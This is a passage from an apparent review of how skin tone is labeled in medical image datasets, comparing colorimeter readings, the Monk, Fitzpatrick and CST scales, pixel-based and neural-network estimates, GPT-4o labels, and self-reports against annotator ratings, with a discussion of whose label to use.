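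The team then checked whether each scale sorts skin into groups of similar measured color. They plotted the colorimeter readings by lightness and yellowness and calculated the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of readings within categories with the distance between the categories' centers. Lower values mean more distinct categories. The index was 2.70 for the Monk scale, 7.59 for the Pantone guide and 10.59 for Fitzpatrick type. Even for the Monk scale, the combined spread of a category and the one it overlaps most is on average 2.7 times the distance between their centers. A second index, which runs from −1 to 1, was close to 0 for all three scales, also indicating that none of them separates skin colors well.

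Fitzpatrick type was at a disadvantage in this test because each patient had one type for the whole body, while the raters chose a separate Monk shade for each site. A patient's forehead and sole were therefore in the same Fitzpatrick category even if their colors differed. This cannot fully explain Fitzpatrick type's poor results, because it also had the worst Davies-Bouldin index at most individual body sites. On the other index, the Pantone guide was the worst at every site.

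To compare photographs with in-person ratings, one of the raters judged the same skin again at least four weeks later from whole-body images on a screen. Ratings from photographs taken under white light were on average 0.70 shades lighter than those made in person, while ratings from photographs taken under cross-polarized light, which uses filters to remove glare, were 0.15 shades darker. Because the same person made all these ratings, differences between raters cannot explain the shift. In an archive that mixes the two kinds of photograph, ratings could therefore differ by almost a full shade between patients with the same skin tone.

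Through the Centaur Labs app, 1,327 people labeled 2,404 dermoscopic images (close-ups taken through a lit magnifying device) of 618 lesions. Their combined label matched the clinic's Fitzpatrick type in 55.8% of cases. Agreement was highest for type VI (79.6%) and type I (74.2%) and lowest for type IV (36.1%). Some mismatches were not labeling mistakes, because the clinic's types describe how skin reacts to the sun, which a close-up does not show.

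The melanoma classifier that Weir and colleagues ran gave higher average risk scores to lesions on skin of Monk shades 8 and 9. Because the lesions were presumed benign, the higher scores suggest that patients with very dark skin might face more false alarms, but they do not measure how often the classifier misses cancers. The team took no colorimeter readings at the lesion sites, so the study does not show whether such readings would reveal the difference more clearly than the Monk scale does.

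The cancer center has publicly released the *MSKCC Skin Tone Labeling Dataset*, which contains 4,879 images from the study with their ratings and colorimeter readings. Anyone who credits the source may use it, so other teams can test their labeling methods against the same readings.

### Calculating skin color from pixels

Many researchers who work with archives apply the ITA formula to the image itself. A program selects pixels of healthy skin, converts their red, green and blue values into lightness and yellowness, and calculates an angle.

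The methods differ mainly in which pixels they use. Kinyanjui, Odonga and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Skin Tone and Effects on Classification Performance in Dermatology Datasets*, used software to outline the lesion and then measured the skin around it. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei (2022), in *Detecting Melanoma Fairly*, took eight small squares from around the edges of each image and kept only the lightest. They reasoned that lesions are mostly darker than the surrounding skin and that choosing the lightest square would reduce the effect of uneven lighting.

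That rule also tends to select squares with glare. Suppose a patient's skin has a lightness of 40 and a yellowness of 15, which gives an angle of −34°, in the "dark" class. If glare raises the lightness of one square to 48, the program will keep that square and calculate an angle of −8°, in the "brown" class. An auditor who uses these labels will undercount patients with dark skin.

*Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (Kalb et al., 2023) compared four pixel-based methods on a widely used set of skin lesion images and found that they disagreed strongly. Two audits of the same images could therefore place different patients in the dark-skin group if they used different methods. The images came without skin measurements, so the comparison could not show which method was right.

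For 474 sites of normal skin, Weir and colleagues calculated the angle from the median color of each dermoscopic image and compared it with the colorimeter's. The ICC was between 0.00 and 0.19, depending on whether the light was polarized and whether the lens touched the skin. The test was easy in one respect, because there was no lesion to exclude.

They attribute the poor result to the lighting and to the way each camera processes color. Dark corners, stickers and pen marks can also distort the calculation. Automatic exposure brightens an image filled with dark skin and darkens one filled with pale skin, which makes patients' skin tones look more alike than they are.

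Researchers still use the method. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) calls the angle "well-established" and calculates it from image pixels. *Exploring the Impact of Skin Color on Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2026) uses the full distribution of pixel angles in each image instead of a single value. This captures uneven skin color, but a lamp that makes every pixel too light will shift the whole distribution.

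### A network trained on colorimeter readings

Software can do better if it is trained on images paired with colorimeter measurements of the skin. In *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network to predict the colorimeter's three color values and another to predict Fitzpatrick type.

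The team first trained both networks on Fitzpatrick labels from five public image collections, including PAD-UFES-20 and Fitzpatrick17k, and on 10,000 synthetic images with known melanin content. It then trained them further on the Memorial Sloan Kettering data. For this step, the team divided the patients into five groups, so no patient's images were in both the training and test sets. It trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been the test set.

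The predicted angles agreed closely with the colorimeter's, with an ICC of 0.94. On the same images, Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei's method had an ICC of 0.58, and a method that groups pixels by color had 0.44. These figures are higher than the 0.00 to 0.19 that Weir and colleagues found, but they are not directly comparable because Benčević and colleagues used the ICC for consistency, which does not penalize a method for making every patient look too light by the same amount. A separate check showed little offset of this kind for their own network.

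An ICC of 0.94 still leaves sizable errors for individual images. The patients covered nearly the full range of human skin color, which raises the ICC. If their angles had a standard deviation of about 30 degrees, as forehead readings did in the study by Lipnick and colleagues, the difference between the network and the colorimeter would have a standard deviation of 10 to 11 degrees. With errors of that size, the network can tell light skin from dark but will often put a patient in a class next to the correct one.

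The network for Fitzpatrick type was weaker, with a weighted kappa of 0.53 against the clinic's types, compared with 0.66 for the crowd. However, it was within one type of the clinic's label slightly more often (85% against 81%). On average, it rated type I images 1.19 types too dark and type VI images 0.85 types too light.

The team then ran both networks on two public datasets that lack these labels. The Fitzpatrick network assigned types V and VI to 0.9% (about 300) of the 33,126 images in ISIC 2020, a standard dataset for melanoma detection, and to 0.6% (about 30) of the 5,240 lesions in MILK10k. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, since the network tends to rate dark skin too light. But the other network also predicted almost no angles below −25°, so both results indicate a severe shortage of dark skin.

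The main weakness is that all the training and testing against measured skin color used one small study. Only 47 patients had colorimeter readings, so the skin color network learned from about 38 people at a time. Its 1,385 test images are repeated pictures of those 47 people, taken at one hospital with two kinds of camera. A network can learn how particular cameras render skin and then fail on images from other cameras. Benčević and colleagues acknowledge that no comparable dataset exists for an outside test, so the counts for ISIC 2020 and MILK10k are extrapolations. The skin color network also learned only from normal skin, and its accuracy on images of lesions is unknown.

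Standard color correction does not solve the camera problem. When the team applied a common program that estimates the color of the light from the whole image, the kappa for Fitzpatrick type fell from 0.53 to 0.51. Skin fills most of a dermoscopic image, so the program can attribute some of the skin's color to the light and remove it. A better option for a clinic that wants to use the network would be to take colorimeter readings from some of its own patients and compare them with the predictions.

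### A warning from the orthopedic literature

General-purpose AI models can also assign skin types without training on skin measurements. *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature* (Goyal, Adio and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label figures from 14 orthopedic journals. The instructions described each Fitzpatrick type and told the model to judge the patient's underlying pigment, allowing for blood and betadine, a brown antiseptic. Of the 2,025 figures that showed skin, 4.8% had types V or VI.

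One dermatologist rated 129 figures as a check on the model's labels. On the six-type scale, the model's label matched the dermatologist's exactly in 45.7% of cases and was within one type in 90.7%. The exact agreement is only slightly below the 50% to 55% that Groh and colleagues found between dermatologists on textbook images.

The study's conclusions, however, are based on three groups, light (I and II), medium (III and IV) and dark (V and VI). GPT-4o and the dermatologist chose the same group for 67.4% of the figures. Because about 81% of the figures showed light skin, chance alone would produce agreement on about 58%, and a program that always answered "light" would have matched the dermatologist more often than GPT-4o did. Unweighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.22.

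The check also provides very little evidence about dark skin, because the dermatologist placed only four of the 129 figures (3.1%) in the dark group. The model was not fully consistent either. When the team ran 200 figures again, the model gave the same type for 69.4% and the same group for 87.2%.

These labels are still adequate for the study's main finding. The model rated skin 0.39 types darker than the dermatologist on average, so the true share of dark skin in the journals is probably lower than 4.8%. They would be a poor basis for a fairness audit, which requires knowing which images show dark skin, not just roughly how many do. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better, but developers who use them should check them on a sample with many more dark-skinned patients.

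### The choices behind a measured label

The angle itself can fairly be called objective, but people chose the boundaries between the ITA classes, which Del Bino and colleagues describe as an objective way to classify skin. The more than 35,000 European readings behind the original boundaries came from a 1991 study of tanning. The boundaries suit research such as *A colorimetric comparison of sunless with natural skin tan*, which uses them to describe forearm color, but they are less suitable for a dataset meant to cover all skin colors.

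In the study by Lipnick and colleagues, forehead angles in the "dark" class ranged from −30° to −76°. The original scheme divides a similarly wide range, from 10° to 55°, into three classes. Researchers can change the class boundaries, as Kinyanjui and colleagues did when they split the "light" class at 48°.

If a single class covers all skin below −30°, a study could fill its quota for dark skin with people just below that cutoff and include nobody with very dark skin. Lipnick and colleagues therefore propose −50° as the cutoff for dark skin. According to Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, the FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters defines very dark skin as below −50° and would require at least 12.5% of a study's participants to be in that range.

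The table shows how the choice of cutoff and body site changed the share of people counted as dark in the study by Lipnick and colleagues.

| Body site | Below −30° | Below −50° |
|---|---|---|
| Back of the fingertip | 16.4% | 9.1% |
| Forehead | 13.6% | 6.5% |
| Inner upper arm | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| Pad of the fingertip | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Between 0.1% and 16.4% of essentially the same group counted as having dark skin, depending on where the skin was measured and which cutoff was used. The figures can vary this much even when the device is accurate and the person using it is unprejudiced. But someone who wants a study to look diverse can get a higher figure by measuring skin that gets a lot of sun and using the older cutoff.

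Published studies have measured skin tone on different parts of the body. Diamantidis and colleagues measured the back of the forearm, and Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues the forehead. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (2026) studied devices that England's National Health Service gave COVID patients to use at home. It took the median of four readings on the back of the hand and used the six standard classes. Two datasets that report measured skin tone in degrees may therefore not be comparable.

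The best site for measuring skin color depends on the suspected cause of the error. To study how melanin affects a pulse oximeter, Vasudevan and colleagues recommend measuring where the sensor sits, although fingertips vary so little in pigment that some devices may not be precise enough to detect the differences. They consider the face a better site for studying the effects of how other people perceive the patient.

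## Self-reports and annotator ratings compared on the same people

Most datasets include only one kind of skin tone label, so their users cannot compare it with another. A few studies have collected both self-reported and perceived labels for the same people. Some found close agreement and others found little. The results depend heavily on what the annotators could see, how varied the patients were and which statistic the researchers used.

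### Ninety patients in San Francisco

Cu and colleagues made the most detailed comparison based on photographs. Their 90 patients were adults who had surgery at San Francisco's veterans' hospital in 2023 and 2024, and the images came from a project to detect pain from video of the face. The median age was 72, and 77% of the patients were men, 48% were white and 10% were Black. Patients chose the number that best matched their skin on printed Fitzpatrick and Monk charts. The most common answers were Fitzpatrick type II and Monk shade 4.

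The three annotators saw only patches of skin from the forehead and both cheeks, which software had cut out of each image. Each annotator rated every patch three times on each scale, in random order, or 810 ratings per scale (90 patients, three patches, three repeats). The annotators did not know the patients' answers, and they worked on their own computers with uncalibrated screens.

The annotators agreed with one another about equally well on the two scales:

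| Agreement between annotators | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| ICC for the average of all three | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 1 and 2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 1 and 3 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Weighted kappa, annotators 2 and 3 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Kendall's W (shared ranking) | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Most of the disagreement involved the third annotator. With only three annotators, one who tends to choose lighter or darker shades can noticeably shift the average that Cu and colleagues compared with the patients' answers.

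Patients often placed themselves near the ends of a scale, while annotators kept to the middle, so annotators tended to give a darker label to people who called themselves light and a lighter label to people who called themselves dark. Cu and colleagues subtracted each patient's own score from the annotators' score and correlated the difference with the patient's own score. The correlation was −0.82 on the Fitzpatrick scale and −0.84 on the Monk scale. They suggest that annotators avoid the ends of any scale, and that patients' internalized biases and the annotators' own backgrounds may also contribute.

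### A correlation built into the arithmetic

The patient's own score appears in both of the quantities being correlated, once by itself and once inside the difference, and this alone produces a negative correlation. Correlations this strong are therefore not necessarily evidence of a deep disagreement between patients and annotators.

If an annotator ignored the photographs and labeled everyone Monk 4, the annotator's label minus the patient's own would be +2 for a patient who chose shade 2 and −4 for one who chose shade 8. This difference would have a correlation of exactly −1 with the patients' own scores, even though the annotator treated every race alike.

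In general, the result depends on *r*, the correlation between the annotators' scores and the patients' scores, and *k*, the standard deviation of the annotators' scores divided by that of the patients' scores.

correlation with the difference = (r × k − 1) / √(1 + k² − 2 × r × k)

Suppose the annotators' scores have half the standard deviation of the patients' scores and correlate with them at 0.5. The formula then gives a correlation of −0.75/0.87, or about −0.87. This is stronger than either correlation in the San Francisco study, even though the calculation doesn't use race. Other combinations give the following results.

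| Correlation between the two scores (r) | Relative spread of annotators' scores (k) | Correlation between the difference and patients' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.93 |

In the last row, the annotators rank the patients almost exactly as the patients rank themselves, yet the correlation is the strongest in the table because the annotators use a narrower part of the scale.

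Bland and Altman (1995), in *Comparing methods of measurement*, showed that plotting the difference between two measurements against one of them makes the difference appear to depend on the size of the measurement even when it does not. They recommended plotting it against the average of the two instead. Stroke researchers have the same problem because they calculate recovery by subtracting a patient's first score from a later one. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* describes how, even when the two sets of scores are random and unrelated, first scores and recovery have a correlation of about −0.71. For scores like these, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* treats −0.71, not 0, as the value to expect when nothing of interest is going on. A correlation of −0.82 is much less striking when compared with −0.71 than with 0.

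Random error in the patients' answers would have a similar effect. Each patient gave one answer per scale, while the annotators' score averaged many ratings, so chance affected the patients' answers more. If the annotators' averages were perfectly correct and half the variation in patients' answers were random, the correlation would again be −0.71. The ends of the scale add to the problem because annotators who disagree with a patient's answer can only go darker if the patient chose type I and only lighter if the patient chose type VI.

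The correlation is therefore not evidence for or against racial bias. Cu and colleagues also did not test for it directly, since their statistical model adjusted for the part of the face and the annotator's confidence but not for race. Only about nine of the patients were Black, too few for a reliable test.

### How closely the annotators followed the patients

The same study also reports slopes for each step in the patients' self-reported score, −0.727 for Fitzpatrick type and −0.823 for Monk shade, but the paper describes what they measure in two incompatible ways. The text presents them as changes in the annotators' score, which would mean that patients who called themselves dark looked lighter to the annotators than patients who called themselves light. A note under the results table describes the outcome as the difference between the two scores.

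The published numbers fit the second description much better. A slope of −0.727 for the difference means that the annotators' score rose by 1 − 0.727, or 0.27 types, for each type the patient moved up the scale. Combining this slope with the correlation of −0.82 gives rough values for *r* and *k*:

| | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in annotators' score per step on the patients' side | 0.27 | 0.18 |
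| Correlation between the two scores (r) | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Relative spread of annotators' scores (k) | 0.58 | 0.56 |

These values match the finding that annotators kept to the middle of the scale. Under the first description, the annotators' scores would have to spread 1.4 times as widely as the patients' and run in the opposite direction. The values are approximate because the slopes come from a model that includes other variables and the correlations use ranks. Checking the name of the outcome variable in the public analysis code would settle which description is correct.

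A fairer test, Oldham's method, correlates the difference between the two scores with their sum or average. It gives zero whenever the self-reports and annotator ratings are equally spread out. With the values above, it gives about −0.55 on either scale. So the annotators did use a narrower range than the patients, but the original correlations make the pattern look stronger than it is.

The weak relationship between the labels is the more worrying result for a dataset maker. If one patient chose Monk 3 and another chose Monk 8, the annotators' scores for them would differ by less than one shade on average, based on the slope above. An auditor would almost certainly put these two patients in different groups using their own labels, but might put them in the same group using the annotators' labels.

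The photographs probably caused some of the problem. Annotators rated the right cheek 0.39 Fitzpatrick types and 0.30 Monk shades darker than the forehead, but their ratings of the left cheek and the forehead did not differ significantly. A person's two cheeks usually have similar skin, so uneven light or camera position is a more likely cause of the difference than pigment. Ratings differed more between the forehead and the right cheek than between patients whose self-reported skin tones were one step apart.

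The patients' self-ratings may have been unreliable too. They rated themselves in recovery rooms, wards and intensive care, under different lighting and with no mirror. Without an instrument reading of their skin color, nobody can tell whether the patients or the annotators were more accurate.

### A colorimeter as the judge

In two studies sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security, Cook and colleagues compared skin tone ratings with colorimeter readings of the rated person's skin. In the first, 1,747 volunteers rated their own skin. In the second, 1,523 volunteers rated photographs of eight other people. The studies did not collect both self-reports and ratings by others for the same faces.

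Cook and colleagues measured each volunteer's skin color on both hands and both sides of the face. The left and right sides of the face differed by an average of 3.5 CIELAB units, counting lightness, redness and yellowness together. The team took this as the smallest error to expect from a person judging by eye.

They also designed a new chart, the Colorimetric Skin Tone (CST) scale. Its ten shades are evenly spaced in lightness from an L* of 70 down to 20, about 5.6 units apart. To make the shades realistic, the team used 2,517 earlier facial readings to find the usual hue and strength of color at each level of lightness. The volunteers used a tablet to rate themselves on this chart and the Monk scale, and they also answered a written Fitzpatrick question.

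Cook and colleagues also found that when White and Black volunteers had the same measured skin lightness, the White volunteers rated their own skin as lighter on all three scales.

| Self-ratings | Fitzpatrick | CST | Monk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in L* that corresponds to one step | 14.7 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Gap between white and Black volunteers, in steps | 0.32 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| The same gap in L* units | 4.7 | 6.0 | 8.6 |

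The last row is the gap divided by the effect of lightness. On the Monk scale, one unit of L* changed a person's own rating by 0.136 shades, so the gap of 1.17 shades is equivalent to 8.6 units of L* (1.17 ÷ 0.136). A white and a Black volunteer with identical readings therefore described themselves as if their skin differed by that much in lightness.

On the Monk scale, Asian and Hispanic volunteers also rated themselves darker than white volunteers with the same reading, by 8.9 and 7.7 units respectively. This may be because people choose a shade partly by what they think someone of their race should look like, but the volunteers were not asked why they chose theirs.

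Measurement error could account for part of the gap. A single reading covers only 7 mm² of skin, so it does not perfectly capture a person's overall color. Suppose the average L* of white and Black volunteers differs by 20 units, and 10% of the variation in readings within each group is noise. When a white and a Black volunteer have the same reading, the white volunteer's skin would be about 2 units lighter on average (10% of 20), because a reading that is unusual for a group is more likely to be in error. That would explain only a small part of the 8.6-unit gap.

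The display had nearly as much influence as race. Half of the volunteers saw the charts on a white background and half on gray. Those who saw white chose lighter shades, by 0.70 steps on the Monk scale (5.2 units of L*) and 1.12 steps on the CST scale (5.5 units), because the swatches look darker on white. A clinic that switches its form from a gray to a white page could therefore make its new patients look lighter in its records than its old ones. Ratings also differed by nearly 3 units of L* between the two test locations.

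### The case for the CST scale

The CST scale did better than the Monk scale on most of the tests. The five lightest Monk shades matched the measured skin color of the people who chose them less closely than the corresponding CST shades did. People's own ratings also tracked measured lightness somewhat more closely on the CST scale. A model using skin color, race, background and location explained 61% of the variation in CST ratings, 57% in Monk ratings and 30% in answers to the Fitzpatrick question.

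People's preference between the scales depended on the background color. On a gray background, volunteers in every racial group more often said the CST scale had the better match for their skin. On a white background, Black volunteers still favored the CST scale, but Asian, Hispanic and white volunteers favored the Monk scale. Cook and colleagues recommend gray because few photographs have a white background.

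The comparison somewhat favors the CST scale, because the same laboratory designed that scale, took the readings behind it and ran the tests. The main test was closeness to colorimeter readings, which the CST scale was built to match, while the Monk scale's designer also wanted people to feel represented. The CST scale explained 61% of the variation and the Monk scale 57%, a small enough difference that a clinic already using the Monk scale has little reason to relabel its images. Switching scales would not remove the racial gap, although the gap was smaller on the CST scale when expressed in units of lightness.

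### Eight faces and three cameras

For the second study, the team chose four men and four women from an earlier data collection, half of them Black and half white. Within each combination of race and gender, one person had the lightest reading and the other the darkest. Each person had been photographed with three different cameras on the same day. Volunteers saw one photograph of each person, from a randomly chosen camera, and rated it on either the Monk or the CST scale.

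At the same measured lightness, the volunteers rated white subjects 2.07 shades lighter than Black subjects on the Monk scale and 2.18 shades lighter on the CST scale. One unit of L* changed a Monk rating by 0.1173 shades, so the racial gap converts to lightness as follows:

2.069 shades ÷ 0.1173 shades per unit = 17.6 units of L*

The same calculation for the CST scale gives 13.3 units. The racial gap in shades was almost the same on both scales, but the Monk figure of 17.6 units is larger because each Monk shade stood for 8.5 units of lightness in this study, compared with 6.1 for a CST shade. The lightness of all the volunteers in the first study ranged from about 30 to 70, so 17.6 units is close to half the range.

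Raters of every race saw the white subjects as lighter than the other subjects. The photographs do not explain this gap, because the lightness of the faces in the images did not divide along racial lines. Black raters gave lighter ratings than white raters did, but only by about a third of a shade. Raters agreed closely with one another, with an ICC between 0.81 and 0.92 depending on the scale and camera.

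A two-shade gap can change an audit's results. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same skin tone reading, but annotators rate them Monk 4 and Monk 6. Under the FDA's draft grouping for pulse oximeters, the first patient counts as light and the second as medium. If a system performs worse in the medium group, the auditor cannot tell whether the cause is darker skin or another difference between white and Black patients, such as their diseases or the clinics they attended.

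The raters corrected for about three quarters of the difference in brightness between cameras. The same people's faces were about 23 units of L* darker in photos from the darkest camera than in photos from the lightest, but the ratings shifted by the equivalent of only 5 to 6 units. Raters could presumably judge the exposure from the rest of the picture. A program that averages the pixels of the face cannot correct for exposure this way, and neither can an annotator who sees only a patch of cheek.

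### How far to trust the estimate

The second study had many raters but photographs of only eight people. Its model estimated a baseline and the effects of each person's skin lightness, hue, strength of color, race and gender, which makes six quantities estimated from eight people. Such a model can fit these eight faces almost perfectly even if another eight would lead to different estimates. The confidence interval around the Monk gap, from 1.79 to 2.34 shades, is narrow mainly because there were many raters.

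The comparison at equal lightness rests on even fewer people, just two pairs, because only the lightest Black subjects and the darkest white subjects had similar readings. The team picked these people for their extreme readings, so measurement error probably made the pairs look slightly closer in lightness than they were. The white subjects' skin may have been somewhat lighter than the Black subjects'. Judging by the 3.5-unit difference between the two sides of a face, this error is likely to be a few units, which could shrink the gap of 13 to 18 units but not erase it.

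The eight people also differed in many ways besides race. Lip color, for example, can make skin look lighter or darker. The experiments with randomly assigned names changed only one cue, and ratings shifted by about a quarter of a shade. The two-shade gap is larger, as expected, because it reflects everything about a face that raters associate with light or dark skin. Correcting a dataset by moving every white person two shades darker would therefore be a mistake.

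Even so, the effect is in the same direction as in earlier experiments on faces and in the first study, which had far more people. The racial gap in ratings, measured in units of lightness, was about twice as large when people rated photographs of others as when they rated themselves. Asking patients to rate their own skin tone therefore seems to reduce the influence of race on the label without removing it.

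### Photographs from people searching the web

Medical photographs seldom show the face, and one public dataset has both self-reports and annotator ratings for such images. *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads* (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes this dataset, the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), which researchers at Google and Stanford collected. Starting in March 2023, they placed advertisements next to searches such as "rash pictures" and invited adults in the United States to send in photographs of their skin. The dataset has 10,408 images from 5,033 contributions. Staff removed faces, tattoos and anything else that could identify a person.

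Contributors could report how their skin reacts to the sun by choosing one of six options, from "always burns, never tans" to "never burns, always tans". About half did, fewer than answered any other question. One to three dermatologists then estimated the Fitzpatrick type from the photographs. Two trained annotators without medical backgrounds, one in the United States and one in India, assigned Monk shades to each contribution.

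| Fitzpatrick type | Contributors' own answers | Dermatologists' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| I | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| II | 24.9% | 40.2% |
| III | 30.4% | 32.8% |
| IV | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| V | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| VI | 6.6% | 0.6% |

The dermatologists' average was about half a type lighter than the contributors'. The big difference is at the dark end of the scale, where contributors chose type VI more than eleven times as often as the dermatologists did. Avoiding both ends of the scale does not explain the lighter average, because the dermatologists used type I almost as often as the contributors did and used types III and IV slightly less often.

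The two columns do not cover the same people, since half of the contributors skipped the question. If people with type VI skin were more willing than others to answer, their share in the first column would be too high. But even if nobody who skipped the question had type VI skin, the people who reported type VI would make up 3.3% of all contributors, still more than five times the dermatologists' figure.

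Much of the gap may exist because the two labels describe different things. A woman with light brown skin who never burns can truthfully choose the last option, which counts as type VI, while a dermatologist who sees light brown skin in her photograph will probably choose type IV. Phone cameras may also contribute by brightening pictures that show mostly dark skin. The dermatologists received the contributors' demographic answers along with the images, so they had some cues to race even without seeing faces.

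The American and Indian Monk labels had almost the same average shade, 2.8 and 3.0, but the Indian labels were more spread out. Shade 1 accounted for 10.4% of the Indian labels and 4.1% of the American ones, while shades 6 to 10 accounted for 8.0% of the Indian labels and 3.8% of the American ones. An auditor who defined dark skin as shade 6 or above would therefore find about twice as many dark-skinned contributors with the Indian labels. Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to geography, but a few annotators' habits could produce the same pattern.

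In both sets of Monk labels, fewer than 1.5% of contributions are in shades 8 to 10. Few people with very dark skin may have taken part, and the share of Black contributors was lower than in the US population. It is also possible that both groups of annotators rated dark skin too light. There are no colorimeter readings for these contributors, so we cannot distinguish between the two explanations using this dataset.

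SCIN is still useful for anyone deciding which kind of label to use, because its labels are public. An auditor can group a system's results on the images by the contributors' answers, then by the dermatologists' estimates, and check whether the conclusion changes. The same test isn't possible on the Monk scale because contributors never rated themselves on it.

### Why other studies find close agreement

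Patients and observers agreed much more closely when they met in person, as in the Rotterdam study by Diamantidis and colleagues. In Canada, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the Fitzpatrick types 52 people reported for themselves and those an experimenter assigned them.

The San Francisco study does not report a kappa between patients and annotators, but the earlier estimates of *r* and *k* allow a rough comparison with Rotterdam. If kappa is calculated with squared weights, as in the Rotterdam figures, and annotators and patients have the same average rating, it equals 2 × r × k / (1 + k²). That gives about 0.41 for Fitzpatrick type and 0.27 for Monk shade. The averages differed, so the true values should be lower.

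| | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, in person | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| San Francisco, from photographs (rough upper limit) | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Part of the difference arises because the Rotterdam and Canadian teams both tried to recruit people with a wide range of skin tones, which raises kappa and the correlation.

The Rotterdam figures show that this cannot be the whole explanation. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen participants was about 13, so a Monk kappa of 0.91 means that the average squared disagreement between patients and investigators was about 1.2. In a clinic with less varied patients, where the average squared difference between two patients was 4, the same disagreements would give a kappa of 1 − 1.2/4, or 0.70, which is still far above 0.27.

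The most plausible reason for the rest is how the annotators saw the skin. In Rotterdam, patients and annotators could look at the same skin in the same light, while in San Francisco the annotators judged cropped photographs that the patients never saw. Cropping also removed the kind of surroundings that helped Cook's raters allow for the camera's effect on skin tone. No study has varied these conditions one at a time on the same patients, so how much each matters is unknown.

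Agreement in person may also be weaker for some groups than the overall figures suggest. At the dermatology practice Bhanot and colleagues studied, patients' ratings of their own Fitzpatrick type differed from their clinicians' ratings more often among men and patients with darker skin, according to Practical Dermatology.

Close agreement does not rule out racial bias either. In Cook's studies, people shifted their ratings of themselves and of others in the same direction, lighter for white people and darker for Black people. If a patient and an investigator both make that shift, their labels will match but both will be wrong. The Rotterdam team could partly test for this, because it recorded each participant's country of birth and took a reading of the forearm. If patients with the same reading but different countries of birth chose different Monk shades for themselves, and the investigator's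 ratings differed in the same way, the two labels would share a bias that kappa cannot detect.

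## Choosing whose label to use

Even when perceived and self-reported labels agree, dataset makers choosing between them have to decide who is entitled to describe a patient and which property of the patient matters for their question. Collins, Brown and colleagues, in *Skin Color and Tone as Biomedical and Social Determinants of Health Data*, treat skin tone as both biomedical and social information, but people who argue about labels often consider only one of the two.

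### Authority over one's own description

Andrews, Zhao and colleagues at Sony AI (2023) argue in detail for self-reported labels in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation*, which explains how to build image datasets of people for testing computer vision systems. They recommend collecting labels from the people in the pictures, who know their own attributes and surroundings. Annotators who guess at race or gender tend to rely on stereotypes, and a wrong guess can cause psychological harm.

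They also want people to be able to choose several categories, write in an answer, and answer separately for each image, since people's descriptions of themselves change. Andrews and colleagues object to the common practice of discarding images on which annotators disagree, because it can exclude people who do not fit a stereotype, such as multiethnic people. The same practice would distort a skin tone dataset if annotators disagree more about some shades than others.

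Sony AI later released the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (2025) compares it with 27 datasets that researchers had used to test for unfairness. Several of those have very detailed labels for objects and body outlines but little demographic information, none of it self-reported. FHIBE's participants reported which regions of the world their ancestors came from and could give more than one answer. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, FHIBE has more self-reported labels than the other datasets.

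An audit has to compare people with one another. Self-reported labels make this difficult because people with the same skin tone can describe it differently, as white and Black volunteers did in the studies by Cook and colleagues.

A defender of self-reports can answer that annotators do no better, since the racial gap in the same studies was about twice as large when volunteers rated photographs of other people. The argument about harm also doesn't depend on accuracy. Even if annotators matched the colorimeter more closely than patients did, a patient could still resent having a stranger decide how dark they are.

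### Whether this authority covers a shade on a chart

The principle is most convincing for traits such as race and gender. If a man with light skin says he is Black, a stranger looking at his photograph cannot correct him, because being Black depends partly on family, history and how he thinks of himself. But anyone can check his claim that his forearm matches Monk shade 9 by holding the chart against it. The participant in Tucson who called their skin "fair" despite a melanin index of about 90 had probably made a mistake, and respecting their identity does not require an auditor to treat the answer as correct.

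Sony's researchers make a similar distinction. Andrews and colleagues list skin color with height, weight and eye color as physical features that can serve as objective measures of diversity, and they warn against using skin tone as a proxy for ancestry. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), a record of how the team labeled FHIBE, puts skin tone under "observable person attributes" and lists demographic information separately.

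Andrews and colleagues give self-identification as an example of promoting people's well-being, and informed consent as an example of respecting autonomy. If the case for self-report rests on well-being, its strength depends on how much harm a wrong label does. A skin tone label that is off by one shade will usually do less harm than a wrong race or gender label.

Other dataset makers have treated skin tone differently from identity. Schumann and colleagues note that Meta's Casual Conversations dataset took gender and age from its participants but skin tone from annotators. They class gender identity and age as non-subjective attributes, and skin tone as subjective even when people rate themselves. Andrews's classification is nearly the reverse, treating skin color as objective. Both classifications weaken the claim that the pictured person has the final word on a shade, because an instrument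 can check the answer if skin tone is objective, and the person's view is one of several if it is subjective.

Skin tone is still more personal than height. Where lighter skin brings status, people may care a great deal about which shade a stranger assigns them.

A reasonable compromise is to give patients full control over the self-reported label but no veto over the others. Staff should not "correct" a patient's answer because a dermatologist disagrees with it. A colorimeter reading or an annotator's rating can sit alongside that answer without overriding it, as long as the dataset states how each label was obtained. Whether the patient consents to any labeling is a separate question.

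### How other people see the patient

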